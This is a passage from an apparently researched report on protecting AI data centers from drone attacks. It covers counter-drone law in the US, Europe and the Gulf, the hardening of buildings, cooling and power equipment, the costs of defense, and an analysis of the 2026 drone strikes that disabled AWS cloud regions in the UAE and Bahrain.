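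Remote ID receivers are probably the safest radio option because drones broadcast Remote ID messages for others to receive. CISA suggests that owners consider these receivers and other detection technology, but advises them to consult a lawyer first. It gives similar advice in its guidance on choosing detection equipment, which Page (2025) reported on in November in *CISA tells critical infrastructure to 'be air aware' as drone threats surge*. According to Unmanned Airspace's *US infrastructure security agency issues drone detection guidance*, CISA tells owners to begin with a risk assessment, choose sensors that suit the site and connect them to their existing cameras and access controls. The guidance does not recommend particular products.

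The White House's *Executive Order 14305—Restoring American Airspace Sovereignty* (2025) required the agencies to revise the advisory within 30 days and to publish guidance for private owners within 60. CISA's guide on suspicious flights, dated July 2025, still referred readers to the 2020 version. Owners should therefore check for a newer version before relying on it.

Owners can also ask the local police to operate the equipment. A federal rule that took effect in July 2026 lets state and local officers detect and track drones after they obtain a certificate. WaterISAC's *U.S. Federal Government Issues New Rule* reports that the online course for the certificate is free, takes about an hour and removes the legal risk that police agencies faced under the wiretap and pen-register laws. The Congressional Research Service says that critical infrastructure sites may receive a standing plan for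 up to 365 days, so police would not need a new plan for each operation.

Contractors can't obtain the certificate. The police must use equipment from an approved list and may not use these powers solely to monitor people exercising First Amendment rights, which should protect many journalists and protesters. An owner would also need an agreement on how fast the police will pass on an alert, because a one-minute delay would use up more than a third of the 158 seconds in the earlier example.

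Even perfect tracking may show only that a drone is flying legally, because the public has a general right to use navigable airspace. The FAA has proposed a rule that would let certain facilities request restrictions on drones overhead. *Drones are the next big security challenge for critical infrastructure* (Swisher, 2026), an opinion article by an executive at a drone-detection company, discussed the rule in August 2026, when it was still a proposal. A restriction would give law-abiding pilots a reason to avoid the site and leave guards with fewer flights to investigate, though it would not keep a determined attacker away.

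## Stopping drones and hardening buildings against them

When a drone heads for a US data center, guards can get people indoors and call the police. Federal law bars nearly every private owner from bringing the drone down. Stopping drones is mostly a job for police and soldiers, but owners can prepare their buildings to survive a hit.

### What can follow an alarm

Taking shelter helps against every kind of drone and needs no permit. Staff on the roof and in the yard should go to inner rooms, away from windows, generators and fuel. In the earlier example, an attack drone was 47 seconds away when the supervisor decided, which is enough time to walk briskly for about 70 meters. It is not enough time to copy recent work from a training run to another site. An illustrative 5-terabyte checkpoint takes 100 seconds to send over a 400-gigabit-per-second link, so a recent copy must already be stored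 elsewhere.

The table compares ways to end the flight itself.

| Method | Works against | Risk to others | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the pilot | Hobbyists and scouts nearby | A confrontation | No help if the pilot is far away or the drone flies itself |
| Jamming | Radio-controlled drones, often several at once | Loss of other radio services; a falling drone | No effect on fiber links; little on some autonomous drones |
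| Taking over the control link | Models that the equipment recognizes | Small if it picks the right drone | Fails with unfamiliar or well-encrypted links |
| Nets | Small, slow drones | A falling drone | Short range, usually one drone per shot |
| Interceptor drones | Small and large drones, including autonomous ones | Debris | Need precise tracking; usually one per target |
| Guns | Any drone within range | Stray bullets and debris | Short range, one target at a time |
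| Missiles | Large attack drones | Debris over a wide area | High price and limited stocks |
| Lasers | Drones in clear view | Eye injuries, including to aircraft pilots | Fog, rain, and several seconds per drone |
| High-power microwaves | Groups of drones at close range | Damage to other electronics | Short range; shielding reduces the effect |

A jammer has to reach the drone's antenna with a stronger signal than the pilot's controller does. If both use similar antennas and the same frequency, the ratio of the two signals is

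*J*/*S* = (*P*ⱼ / *P*꜀) × (*d*꜀ / *d*ⱼ)²

where *P*ⱼ and *P*꜀ are the power of the jammer and the controller, and *d*ⱼ and *d*꜀ are their distances from the drone. For example, a 10-watt jammer 500 meters away would be 1,600 times as strong as a 0.1-watt controller 2 kilometers away.

By the same formula, a neighbor's laptop 10 meters from a 0.1-watt Wi-Fi router and 100 meters from that jammer would receive both signals at equal strength and probably lose its connection. Wireless sensors on the data center's own pumps might also fail. A directional antenna reduces this interference. Jamming satellite navigation is riskier because those signals are so weak near the ground that a small jammer can overpower them for kilometers. Aircraft rely on them, and many data centers use them to set their clocks.

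A drone that loses its control link may hover, land, fall or return to where it took off, depending on its settings, but a drone flying a stored route doesn't need the link. Jamming satellite navigation may push that drone off course, but it could still hit a target as large as a data hall, and some drones can also navigate by camera or motion sensors.

Takeover equipment imitates the controller and commands the drone to land. This causes much less interference than jamming and leaves the drone intact as evidence. But the equipment must be programmed with the way that model communicates, so it has the same problem with unfamiliar drones as a radio receiver that relies on a library of known signals.

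High-power microwaves damage a drone's electronics directly, so they can stop drones that fly without a control link. They are risky to use near a data center because they could also damage its electronics. Metal walls give the servers some protection, but the controls for rooftop fans and outdoor pumps are more exposed.

### Falling debris and simultaneous attacks

A drone keeps moving after a gun or interceptor disables it. A drone flying at 51 meters per second at a height of 100 meters would take about 4.5 seconds to fall and could travel 230 meters forward in that time, ignoring air resistance. An attack drone disabled 150 meters from a data hall may therefore still crash into the roof with its warhead.

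Interceptor drones can meet the target farther out. If one launches 10 seconds after the supervisor's decision and flies straight at the attack drone at 80 meters per second, they meet about 1.1 kilometers from the site. If it misses and a second interceptor launches 10 seconds after the miss, they meet at about 390 meters. Even if nobody hesitates, that leaves almost no time for a third attempt.

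Several drones arriving at once are much harder to stop than one. Suppose a gun crew needs 12 seconds per drone and stops 80% of those it fires at (illustrative figures). In 47 seconds it can fire at only three drones. If ten arrive together, seven reach the site without anyone firing at them, and on average 0.6 of the other three get through. Even with enough crews for all ten, the chance of stopping every drone would be about 11% (0.8^10). Raising the success rate to 95% per drone would increase that chance to about 60%.

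### Who may stop a drone in the United States

US law treats drones as aircraft, so deliberately damaging or disabling one is a crime under the aircraft-sabotage statute, 18 U.S.C. § 32, with a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison. Woods Rogers' *SAFER SKIES Act Expands Domestic Counter-Drone Authority* explains that a few federal agencies already had the power to interfere with drones before Congress changed the law in 2025. Facilities Dive therefore slightly overstates the earlier ban when it says interference was illegal for "any entity". The Departments of Homeland Security and Justice have this power under 6 U.S.C. § 124n, and the Defense and Energy Departments have separate powers for certain sites of their own. An ordinary commercial data center can't count on any of these agencies being present.

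Jamming is also illegal under section 333 of the Communications Act, which bans willful or malicious interference with authorized radio communications. The FCC's *Supporting State, Local, and Tribal Efforts to Counter Drone Threats*, a fact sheet from July 2026, lists who is exempt: federal agencies, others who jam on their behalf or under their oversight, and state and local officers acting under the new SAFER SKIES Act. A data center's guards are exempt only if they act on behalf of a federal agency or under its oversight.

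The FCC also allowed companies with experimental authorization to test jammers on drones they control. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, objects that a federal appeals court has interpreted the ban to cover interference with one's own communications, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026).

President Trump signed the SAFER SKIES Act on December 18, 2025. It extends counter-drone powers to state, local, tribal and territorial police and to prison agencies. As Lawfare points out, these agencies usually secure critical infrastructure and respond first. The interim rule that took effect in July 2026 separates detection, which needs only the online certificate, from mitigation, which includes jamming, seizing and destroying drones. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026) lists the main conditions for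 mitigation:

- Officers must train in person at the FBI's counter-drone center. An officer with only the online certificate may not stop a drone, even in an emergency.
- The agency must use approved technology and have FCC permission for anything that transmits.
- It must notify the FBI at least 30 days ahead, submit a plan at least 7 days ahead and coordinate with the FAA.
- Once the equipment is active, officers must tell air traffic control within five minutes, or as soon as practical.
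- The agency must report any mitigation within 48 hours.

Anyone who knowingly skips the required coordination risks a fine of up to $100,000 per violation. These conditions suit a scheduled event, such as a football final, better than an unexpected drone at a data center. A standing plan of up to a year avoids some of the paperwork, but it doesn't ensure that an officer is on site. If the nearest deputy is 15 minutes away, the drone will have left or hit its target by the time the deputy arrives. Keeping one certified officer on site around the clock takes about five people, each working 1,800 hours a year, and most rural police forces would struggle to spare that many.

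Federal agencies were still working out how to use counter-drone systems near civilians in November 2026, when they signed an agreement on countering drones without compromising civilian safety. The agreement followed a surge in unauthorized flights over sensitive US sites (Vincent, 2026, *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*).

### Flight restrictions under Section 2209

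In Section 2209 of a 2016 aviation law, Congress told the FAA to let owners of certain fixed sites request restrictions on drone flights overhead. The FAA (2026) published its proposed rule on May 6. Dockrell (2026), in *9,000 New Drone Restrictions?*, writes that the comment period ran until August 5 and that the final rule is due in September 2027. The FAA has missed earlier deadlines, and more than a dozen states have passed their own laws in the meantime.

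A private owner now needs a government sponsor to get drone flights restricted over a site. Under the FAA's proposed rule, the owner could apply directly but would have to show that the site is critical infrastructure, that drones threaten particular assets there, and that it already has other protection, according to Venable's *FAA Releases Section 2209 Proposed Rule on Drone Flight Restrictions* (2026). A restriction could last up to five years before renewal. It would extend only to the property line and generally only up to 400 feet (about 120 meters). Many commercial drone operators could still fly through the restricted area if they broadcast Remote ID, notified the site and crossed in the shortest practical time.

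An AI data center could qualify if its loss would seriously harm national security or several other sectors that depend on it. The owner of an inference center that serves hospitals and banks would have a good argument. Unless its models are for defense, a campus that only trains models might not qualify, because its loss would mainly hurt its owner. A data center's power supply could qualify separately, since the proposal includes power plants of at least 500 megawatts and substations of at least 500 kilovolts (345 in most of Texas).

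A flight restriction would not authorize owners to jam or shoot down drones, and a pilot could still film the generators from just outside the property line. The FAA estimates that restricting more than 9,000 sites would cost a total of $21 million to $31 million a year, or roughly $2,300 to $3,400 per site. At that cost, it would be worthwhile for an eligible campus to apply even if the only benefit were having fewer harmless flights to investigate.

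### Europe and the Gulf

France has gone further than the US. A law that took effect in August 2026 lets designated operators of vital infrastructure and their approved contractors stop drones near specified sites. They may act only against an imminent threat or, with authorization, to prevent flights over certain prohibited zones, according to EconoTimes' *France Sets Limits on Drone Defense as Germany, Austria Weigh New Powers* (2026). A state representative must approve the site's protection plan, and a separate permit names the devices, the area and any contractors. Officials must weigh the danger to people and property before they grant the permit.

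The French government is also preparing a catalog of approved equipment. By October, its testing program had listed 17 counter-drone systems (Rugamer, Marchandon and colleagues, 2026, *Europe weighs giving utilities, infrastructure companies more powers to bring down drones*). In Poland, designated security units working for infrastructure operators may destroy, disable or take control of drones in restricted zones around critical energy sites. In Germany, the police are still responsible for stopping drones, but the interior ministry is reviewing whether operators could take part. The review follows the discovery in August of a drone loaded with explosives near a Ukrainian cargo plane at Leipzig/Halle airport.

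Data center owners in Britain have no general power to bring drones down. Jamming is an offense under the Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006, and an owner who damages a drone risks a charge of criminal damage. Police can order a pilot to land, and senior officers can authorize them to interfere with a drone or its radio link.

The United Arab Emirates has relied heavily on controlling who may fly. It banned private drone flights in January 2022, days after a Houthi drone and missile attack killed three people in Abu Dhabi, and began to lift the ban for some users in 2025. A ban makes any small drone suspicious, but it does nothing against one-way attack drones from abroad, which the armed forces have to stop.

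### Whether owners should have the power

The *Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act*, a bill US Senator Tom Cotton introduced in April 2026, would let trained and certified operators of designated sites stop drones that pose a credible threat. It would cover at least nuclear plants and key parts of the electricity grid. A data center would qualify only if the Secretary of Homeland Security designated it as high-risk. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, a sponsor will have to reintroduce it.

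The main argument for such powers is that police may be unable to deal with an immediate threat in time. Woods Rogers' *Senate Bill and FAA May Expand Airspace Protection and Counter Drone Options* gives this warning, and the 47 seconds in the earlier example support it. Cotton told CBS News that critical sites "can't remain sitting ducks." Another argument is that governments have too few soldiers and police to guard every site. General Fabien Mandon made this argument to French legislators, and Austria's defense minister, Klaudia Tanner, has said much the same.

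Opponents of letting operators bring down drones worry about mistakes and liability. Two sources at energy transmission companies on NATO's eastern flank told Rugamer and colleagues that operators may not act until the law settles who is responsible for injuries and damage. Asta Sihvonen-Punkka, who runs the Finnish grid operator Fingrid, wants the authorities and armed forces to remain responsible for stopping drones. Harmless flights far outnumber hostile ones. If one flight in 10,000 near protected sites were hostile, and guards wrongly brought down one harmless drone in 200, they would bring down about 50 harmless drones for every hostile flight.

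The French conditions address much of this, because officials approve particular devices for a particular place. An interceptor over a rural campus's own empty fields endangers few people, while a jammer in a city could disrupt wireless signals for a whole block. A similar US law should also specify in advance who is liable, or owners will buy equipment that their guards are afraid to use. Even then, guards with a few interceptors might stop one or two drones, but not a military attack with dozens.

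### Protection at Ukrainian and Russian energy sites

Ukraine has used three levels of protection for its large transformers. Stone-filled baskets and sandbags stop fragments, concrete structures are meant to withstand attack drones, and much heavier buildings are meant to withstand some missiles. Officials have reported cases in which a drone hit a concrete structure directly and the transformer inside kept working.

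These reports are encouraging, but calculating a success rate also requires counting the failures. Suppose, for illustration, that drones hit 20 protected transformers and destroyed 4, and hit 20 unprotected ones and destroyed 15. The structures would appear to cut the chance of destruction from 75% to 20%. This comparison could mislead if the attacker sent larger warheads against the protected sites. It would also leave out damage to switchgear outside the concrete, which can shut down a substation even if its transformers are intact.

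Russia has tried anti-drone nets, metal barriers and smoke screens. In August 2026, authorities reportedly began putting up metal frames for netting around electrical equipment in Moscow (Antoniuk, 2026, *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats*). But the Russian oil company Rosneft acknowledged in a leaked document that many such defenses could not guarantee safety from explosions or debris.

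Impact energy explains some of that caution. A 1-kilogram drone at 20 meters per second has 200 joules of kinetic energy, which a well-anchored net can absorb. An attack drone of about 200 kilograms at 51 meters per second has 0.26 megajoules, 1,300 times as much and close to that of the small test car at 50 mph. The attack drone may tear through a light net. A stronger screen can make the warhead explode several meters from the equipment, where the blast is weaker, but fragments may still pierce a radiator, so a screen works best with a solid wall behind it.

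Smoke can hide a site from a drone that aims by camera, but not from one that flies to stored coordinates. At a data center cooled by outside air, fans could also draw the smoke into the server halls and set off the fire alarms.

### Weight, air and heat

Builders can enclose a transformer much more easily than a data center. Reinforced concrete 30 centimeters thick weighs about 720 kilograms per square meter, so a roof of it would weigh 108 tonnes over a transformer yard 10 meters by 15 and 28,800 tonnes over a data hall 200 meters on a side. The columns of most existing halls could carry only a small part of that larger load. The owner of a new hall can design for it, but at an existing hall it is more practical to put a separate structure over the most important rooms or equipment.

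A data center also gives off far more heat than a transformer. A transformer that passes on 99.5% of the power it receives gives off about 0.5 megawatts of heat when it supplies a 100-megawatt data center. The data center turns nearly all of the 100 megawatts into heat, about 200 times as much. If dry coolers on the roof release that heat by warming the air by 10 degrees Celsius, they need about 8,300 cubic meters of air every second. A solid shelter over the coolers would block that airflow and stop the cooling.

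A mesh cage around the coolers lets air through but resists its flow. The pressure loss grows roughly with the square of the air's speed, so an owner can reduce it by building the cage larger and farther from the fans. With three times the area, air passes through at a third of the speed and loses about a ninth as much pressure. Snow, ice and leaves can block the mesh, and high walls around the coolers can send hot exhaust back into the intakes. Engineers should test the cage on a hot day at full load before the site depends on it.

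Generators need air for combustion and cooling, so their shelters need openings. Builders can put a concrete wall in front of each opening to block fragments flying straight at it while letting air flow around the wall. Transformers need fire walls between them and a pit to catch leaking oil, or one burning unit may destroy its neighbors.

### Spacing, spares and burial

Leonhard Birnbaum, who runs the German energy company E.ON, has said that operators must assume some attacks will succeed. E.ON has about 2,720 substations in Germany, too many to station a gun crew at each. A data center owner has fewer sites to protect but can make the same assumption.

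Spacing equipment apart limits what one hit can destroy. Suppose a site has 20 generators and needs 15 to carry its load. A single fire might disable all 20 if they stand in one yard, but if they are split among four separate yards of five, losing any one yard leaves exactly enough. This works only if the yards don't share a fuel line, control room or switchgear. Inside the building, fire-resistant walls between halls and around battery rooms similarly limit the damage.

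Spare parts shorten the outage when protection fails. The Baltic states and Poland plan to build bunkers, install anti-drone nets and stockpile grid equipment that is hard to replace. The wait for a large transformer is so long that an AI campus without a spare could lack full power for more than two years. The spare should be kept far enough from the working units that one attack can't destroy both.

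Burial works well for cables, pipes and fuel tanks because they need little or no airflow. An underground data hall would be very hard for a drone to damage, but its coolers would stay exposed because the heat has to reach the surface. An attack on the coolers could leave the hardware intact but unusable until crews repaired them.

### Russia's decree of August 2026

In late August 2026, President Vladimir Putin signed a decree that lets the Russian government temporarily take control of critical infrastructure if the operator fails to protect it adequately, including from drones. The decree covers energy, telecommunications, transport and utilities, among other sectors. Antoniuk, citing the newspaper Kommersant, writes that the new requirements also affect data centers, especially those that host systems for government agencies, banks and major service providers.

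Under the decree, these operators must pay for their own physical defenses or risk losing control of their sites. Nikita Tsaplin, chief executive of the hosting company RUVDS, told Kommersant that some data centers had already begun to strengthen defenses around external engineering equipment. That is a sensible place to start because power and cooling equipment is exposed and easier to enclose than a whole hall. Tsaplin expects capital spending to rise significantly, which will eventually raise prices for customers.

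Location limits what the money can achieve. Russia had 181 data centers in February, and much of its capacity is around Moscow and St. Petersburg, which Ukrainian drones increasingly reach. Some companies considered moving data east of the Urals as early as 2023. The decree came only weeks before the October strikes on Yandex, which left too little time for any large construction project, so the strikes don't show whether the decree works.

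### What an attack costs and what defense costs

Public estimates of the cost of a Shahed-type attack drone usually range from $20,000 to $50,000. A modern Patriot missile costs about $4 million, and the interceptor drones that Ukraine uses against Shaheds cost a few thousand dollars each. A Patriot missile therefore costs 100 times as much as a $40,000 attack drone, while a $3,000 interceptor drone costs less than a tenth as much as the attack drone.

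These ratios leave out the damage the defender avoids. If, for example, a hit on a data hall would cost $200 million and a Patriot has a 90% chance of preventing it, firing the $4 million missile prevents an average of $180 million in damage. The missile is therefore well worth firing, even at 100 times the price of the drone.

Using missiles to defend data centers from drones may be a poor trade for the country. Firing one missile at each of 500 drones would cost $2 billion, while the drones would cost the attacker $20 million. The defender could also run out of missiles long before the attacker ran out of drones, and missiles used to defend a data center would no longer be available to protect places such as hospitals. Attackers can make this worse by adding cheap decoys.

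Even cheap interceptors need someone to watch the sky every day, which adds to their cost. Suppose a trained crew with radar and interceptor drones costs $5 million a year and would prevent the same $180 million loss. The crew pays for itself only if the chance of such an attack exceeds about 2.8% a year. The chance is probably far below that for most US data centers, but it could be well above that for a site within range of a war.

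Passive protection can be worthwhile even when the risk of attack is lower. In an illustrative case, a $3 million concrete structure around a transformer costs $150,000 a year over 20 years, ignoring interest and upkeep. If losing the transformer would cost $30 million and the structure cuts the chance that a hit destroys it from 75% to 20%, the structure saves $16.5 million per hit on average. It would then break even at an average of one hit every 110 years. Where attacks are very unlikely, a spare transformer may be the better purchase because the owner can also use it after an ordinary breakdown.

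## The 2026 strikes on data centers in the Gulf

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran responded with missiles and drones against countries across the Gulf. Within two days, drones had damaged two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one in Bahrain, all belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. The Stack, a technology news site, said this was apparently the first physical attack on a data center of one of the largest cloud companies.

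### Confirmed strikes, claims and denials

| Local date | Event | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Drones hit a data center in the UAE | AWS confirmed it |
| March 2 | Drones hit another UAE data center, and a drone strikes near one in Bahrain | AWS confirmed the strikes; its outage notices suggest the date |
| March 4 | Iran's Revolutionary Guards claim a strike on the Bahrain data center | Probably refers to the damage of March 2 |
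| March 23 | Drone activity disrupts AWS in Bahrain again | AWS confirmed the disruption but no damage |
| April 1 | A strike starts a fire at Batelco, a Bahraini telecommunications company that hosts AWS equipment | Bahrain confirmed a fire at a company it did not name; news reports identified Batelco |
| April 2 | The Guards claim strikes on Oracle in Dubai and Amazon in Bahrain | Dubai denied the Oracle strike; the Bahrain claim probably refers to April 1 |
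| April 4 | Debris from an intercepted projectile hits an Oracle office in Dubai | Dubai's media office reported it |

Sources disagree about when the first strikes happened. AWS's public event log (2026) puts the first impact at around 4:30 a.m. Pacific time on March 1 (4:30 p.m. in the UAE). RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from a British defense think tank, puts the UAE strikes before sunrise, perhaps because someone read Pacific time as local time. AWS first reported trouble at the other two data centers about 17 hours after the first impact. It was then the morning of March 2 in the Gulf but still March 1 on the US west coast, which may be why many accounts give one date for all three.

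Early reports also disagreed about the weapons. AWS at first mentioned only "objects," while 404 Media ran the headline *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. On March 3, some 35 hours after its first outage notice, AWS named drones as the cause. It said drones had "directly struck" the two UAE sites, which rules out the falling debris that some reports had described there.

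The weapon used on April 1 is uncertain. Kanchwala (2026), in *Iran Hits Bahrain Site Hosting Amazon Web Services*, reported missiles, while *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers*, by a doctoral researcher at Georgia Tech, mentions a drone and cites the Financial Times. The damage is better established. Pattanaik (2026), in *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*, wrote that a person familiar with the situation had told the Financial Times that the strike damaged Amazon's cloud operations. AWS later said that it had lost a second Bahrain zone in April, which fits this account, although it did not mention Batelco.

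On April 2 the Guards went further, claiming to have hit Oracle's data center in Dubai and "destroyed" Amazon's in Bahrain, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026). Dubai's government called the Oracle story "fake news" with no basis in fact, Ata and Hilotin reported in *Dubai denies reports of an IRGC 'attack' on an Oracle data centre*. Dubai had reasons to play down any damage, but it would have struggled to hide a wrecked cloud data center from Oracle's customers. The debris recorded in GDELT Cloud's *Debris from intercepted Iranian projectile hits Oracle office in Dubai* (2026) doesn't support the claim either. It hit the front of an office building two days after the claim and caused no fire or injuries.

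### From the impact to the outage

AWS's log records the failure of the first UAE data center, which was part of az2, one of the region's three availability zones (the others are az1 and az3).

1. The impact caused sparks and a fire.
2. The fire department shut off power to the building and its generators while it fought the fire.
3. Servers, storage and databases in az2 went down. AWS posted its first notice about 20 minutes after the estimated time of impact and soon described a "localized power issue."
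4. Firefighters kept the power off. More than five hours after the impact, AWS was still waiting for permission to turn it back on.
5. By the next day, AWS had found that it needed to repair the building, the cooling and the power systems before it could restart.

AWS added that fighting the fires had caused water damage at some of the three sites, without saying which. Water reaching electrical equipment also helped disable the backup generators in the Nashville bombing. In the UAE, the generators may have worked, but firefighters could not safely spray water into a building with live power, so more generators or larger fuel tanks would not have helped. An owner could instead divide a site into sections with separate power and agree with the fire department beforehand on how to shut off power only to the burning section.

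The Bahrain data center lost power without a direct hit. AWS has not said which equipment failed there, but outdoor equipment is especially exposed. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the Financial Times that losing some of the chillers can be enough to shut down a whole data center (cited in Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*).

### Why losing two zones broke the backup plan

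AWS designs each region so that customers can survive the loss of one zone. On the evening of March 1, AWS said that customers running applications across several zones were still unaffected. Its main storage service kept working normally. After az3 failed the next morning, the storage service began rejecting many requests, customers could not launch new servers anywhere in the region, and the website for managing AWS services stopped working properly.

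One reason is how such systems keep copies of data consistent. In a common design, each of three zones holds a copy of a database, and the database accepts a change only when at least two copies confirm it. If one zone fails, the other two can still confirm changes. If two fail, the software in the last zone can't detect whether the others are destroyed or merely unreachable. It stops accepting changes because, if the others were still running, customers could end up with two conflicting versions of a bank balance.

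The surviving zones also need enough spare capacity. If each zone can handle 100 units of work and customers need 180, two zones are enough but one isn't. In the UAE, customers already faced delays in getting new servers after the first strike because so many were moving to az1 and az3 at once.

Zones could be farther apart, but the added distance would slow communication between them. Chan (2026) reports in *Iran's revenge* that all zones in an AWS region are within 100 kilometers of each other. Light in a fiber takes about one millisecond to travel 100 kilometers and back. It takes at least 48 milliseconds to travel from the UAE to Frankfurt and back, about 4,800 kilometers each way. A program that makes 100 changes in a row, and waits for a distant copy to confirm each one, would need about a tenth of a second if the copy were 100 kilometers away and nearly five seconds if the program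 ran in the UAE and the copy were in Frankfurt.

Separating data centers by up to 100 kilometers protects against most fires, floods and local power cuts, but offers little protection against an enemy whose drones can fly that far in about half an hour.

The usual calculation of reliability leaves such an enemy out. Suppose each zone has a 1% chance of being lost in a given year (an illustrative figure) and the zones fail independently. The chance of losing at least two of three is then

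3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 0.03%, roughly once in 3,400 years. Now add a shared cause, such as a war, with a 0.5% chance each year of taking out at least two zones. That alone is about 17 times as likely as two independent losses. It raises the total to about 0.53%, or once in 190 years, even though each zone looks almost as reliable as before.

The shared cause also makes the loss of one zone a stronger warning that another will fail. If failures are independent, only about 1% of the years in which a zone is lost will include the loss of another, compared with about 15% with the shared cause. The chance would be higher still for a customer who knew that the cause was an air attack and that the attacks were continuing. Customers therefore had a chance to move important work out of the region in the 17 hours between the first impact and the failure of az3. But AWS had not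 yet told them that drones were responsible, and its notices that day still recommended the region's other zones as well as other regions.

Using a second region in the Gulf would not have been enough either. AWS's notices of trouble in az3 and in Bahrain came three minutes apart. A customer that kept its data in az2 and its only backup in Bahrain would eventually have lost both copies.

### Banks, payments and data that could not leave

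The failures quickly affected the public. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) lists outages at Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank, at the payment companies Hubpay and Alaan, and at Careem, an app for rides and food delivery. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank told customers that a regional IT disruption had made its digital platform and mobile app unavailable, but did not name AWS.

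Chan's description of the disruption as localized and limited fits the evidence better than Christian's description of it as global. The failures AWS recorded were overwhelmingly in the two damaged regions, whereas earlier software faults at AWS had interrupted services around the world.

From the first days, AWS urged customers to move to another region, but many banks, hospitals and government agencies could not, because the law required them to keep their data inside the country. Christian expects that governments may have to amend such laws to allow backups abroad. A second cloud provider in the same country would satisfy the existing rules and protect against one company's failure, but its buildings would be exposed to the same war. Regulators could allow encrypted copies abroad and require the keys to stay in the country, but customers would then need to store the keys where they would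 survive an attack.

### A recovery that kept getting longer

| Date in 2026 | What AWS expected |
|---|---|
| March 1 | Recovery within hours |
| March 2 | At least a day |
| March 3 | A "prolonged" recovery, with no date |
| April 30 | Several months |
| September 15 | No recovery of some data |

Engineers restored some functions by changing software, without repairing the buildings. By March 3, they had changed the UAE storage service so that customers could save new files and retrieve them. Many older files remained unavailable because they were stored on equipment in the damaged zones.

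On April 30, AWS announced that its UAE region could not reliably support customers' applications and that its Bahrain region was unavailable. It suspended relevant billing in both regions. An Amazon spokesperson said the UAE announcement was about the damage from March, not a new incident, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). The recovery estimate had grown even though a ceasefire was in effect and the attacks had stopped.

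On September 15, AWS gave up trying to restore some of its customers' data (Hindustan Times, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*, 2026). In the UAE, it could not restore anything that customers had stored only in az2. In Bahrain, it could not restore anything stored only in that region, because the damage had spread over several zones and exceeded what its services were designed to withstand. Most Bahrain customers had moved out between the first damage in March and the loss of another zone in April. AWS has not disclosed how many had not left by then, or how much data they lost.

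By mid-November, AWS had posted no further update and still listed its main services in both regions as disrupted. It was replacing damaged equipment in the UAE and had promised news about Bahrain in early 2027. In September, it had also listed az1 among the affected UAE zones, although no drone is known to have hit that zone. Services in az1 had depended on the other two zones from the start.

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Amazon had committed $220 billion to infrastructure in 2026, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). Equipment may be a bigger obstacle, since new cooling equipment or switchgear can take longer to arrive than the 28 weeks between the first strike and the September announcement. AWS may also be reluctant to install new servers where drones could hit them again. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *AWS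 tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, the UAE is considering underground data centers, which would protect servers better than they would protect coolers.

### Whether Iran aimed at the data centers

RUSI considers it "highly likely" that Iran hit the UAE data centers on purpose. Iran had struck other targets in the Gulf fairly precisely, and its drones could easily hit something as large as a data center. Iranian media also presented the attacks as intentional. RUSI suggests three motives:

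- Damage to American data centers could scare off investors, hurting both the Gulf states and US technology companies.
- The strikes might disrupt military computing or show whether it depended on these sites, though Iran probably did not know if any did.
- Outages at banks and shops would make the war felt in daily life.

The Georgia Tech researcher puts more weight on convenience. Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the UAE and Bahrain, and those that got through also hit airports and hotels. Only four struck data centers, counting the one on April 1. Data centers are large, fragile buildings without air defenses of their own, so Iran may have hit them because they were easy targets. The strikes would still have been deliberate, but Iran would have had no particular plan to attack cloud computing.

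A third possibility is that the drones were aimed at something else and hit the data centers by accident. A rough calculation suggests this is unlikely for the UAE, with some reservations. Suppose 40 drones got through and fell at random over 1,000 square kilometers of built-up land, of which AWS's buildings covered 0.2 (all illustrative figures). The chance of two or more direct hits on those buildings would be about 1 in 30,000. But drones do not fall at random, and if all 40 were aimed at industrial districts that covered 20 square kilometers and included the data centers, the chance would rise to about 6%. The likelihood of an accident therefore depends on what was next to the data centers, which AWS has not revealed.

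Iran's statements are weaker evidence than they seem that it targeted the data centers deliberately. State television linked the attack to the data centers' role in enemy military and intelligence work, as The Intercept (2026) reported. Just Security's legal analysis, *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, describes the Guards' stated aim as identifying that role. It finds it unclear how blowing up a building could do so, and notes that the law of war requires an attacker to identify a military target before striking it. There is no public evidence that any military used these sites. US rules generally require the Pentagon's cloud data to stay in the United States or on Pentagon premises unless an official authorizes an exception. Iran also made these statements after the damage was known, when it could gain by claiming that an accidental hit was planned. The semi-official Tasnim agency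 did not publish its list of "enemy technology infrastructure" until March 11.

It is harder to tell whether the March attack in Bahrain targeted the data center. Iran's Fars News Agency said it was deliberate, but this was the only site not hit directly. Just Security leaves open whether the drone narrowly missed the data center or was attacking something nearby. The nearly simultaneous failures in Bahrain and az3 might suggest a coordinated attack on AWS, but with hundreds of drones in the air, they could also be a coincidence.

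The evidence of intent is stronger for April 1, because the Guards had threatened the facilities of 18 companies, most of them American technology firms, a day earlier. But Batelco is Bahrain's largest telecommunications company and might have been a target even without Amazon's equipment.

Iran probably aimed at the two UAE data centers, but its intent in Bahrain in March remains unknown. Whether the strikes were deliberate affects where an owner should build. A site far from ports and military bases would be much safer if the hits were accidents, but if Iran chose the buildings because they belonged to Amazon, moving them a few kilometers would protect them little.

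### Differences from a training campus

These were cloud regions that served thousands of customers, and AWS has not reported that they held a large cluster for training AI models. Some of the effects would be the same at any data center, since firefighters will cut the power to a burning building and a nearby strike may be enough to stop the servers. But a long outage would affect a training cluster quite differently from a cloud region.

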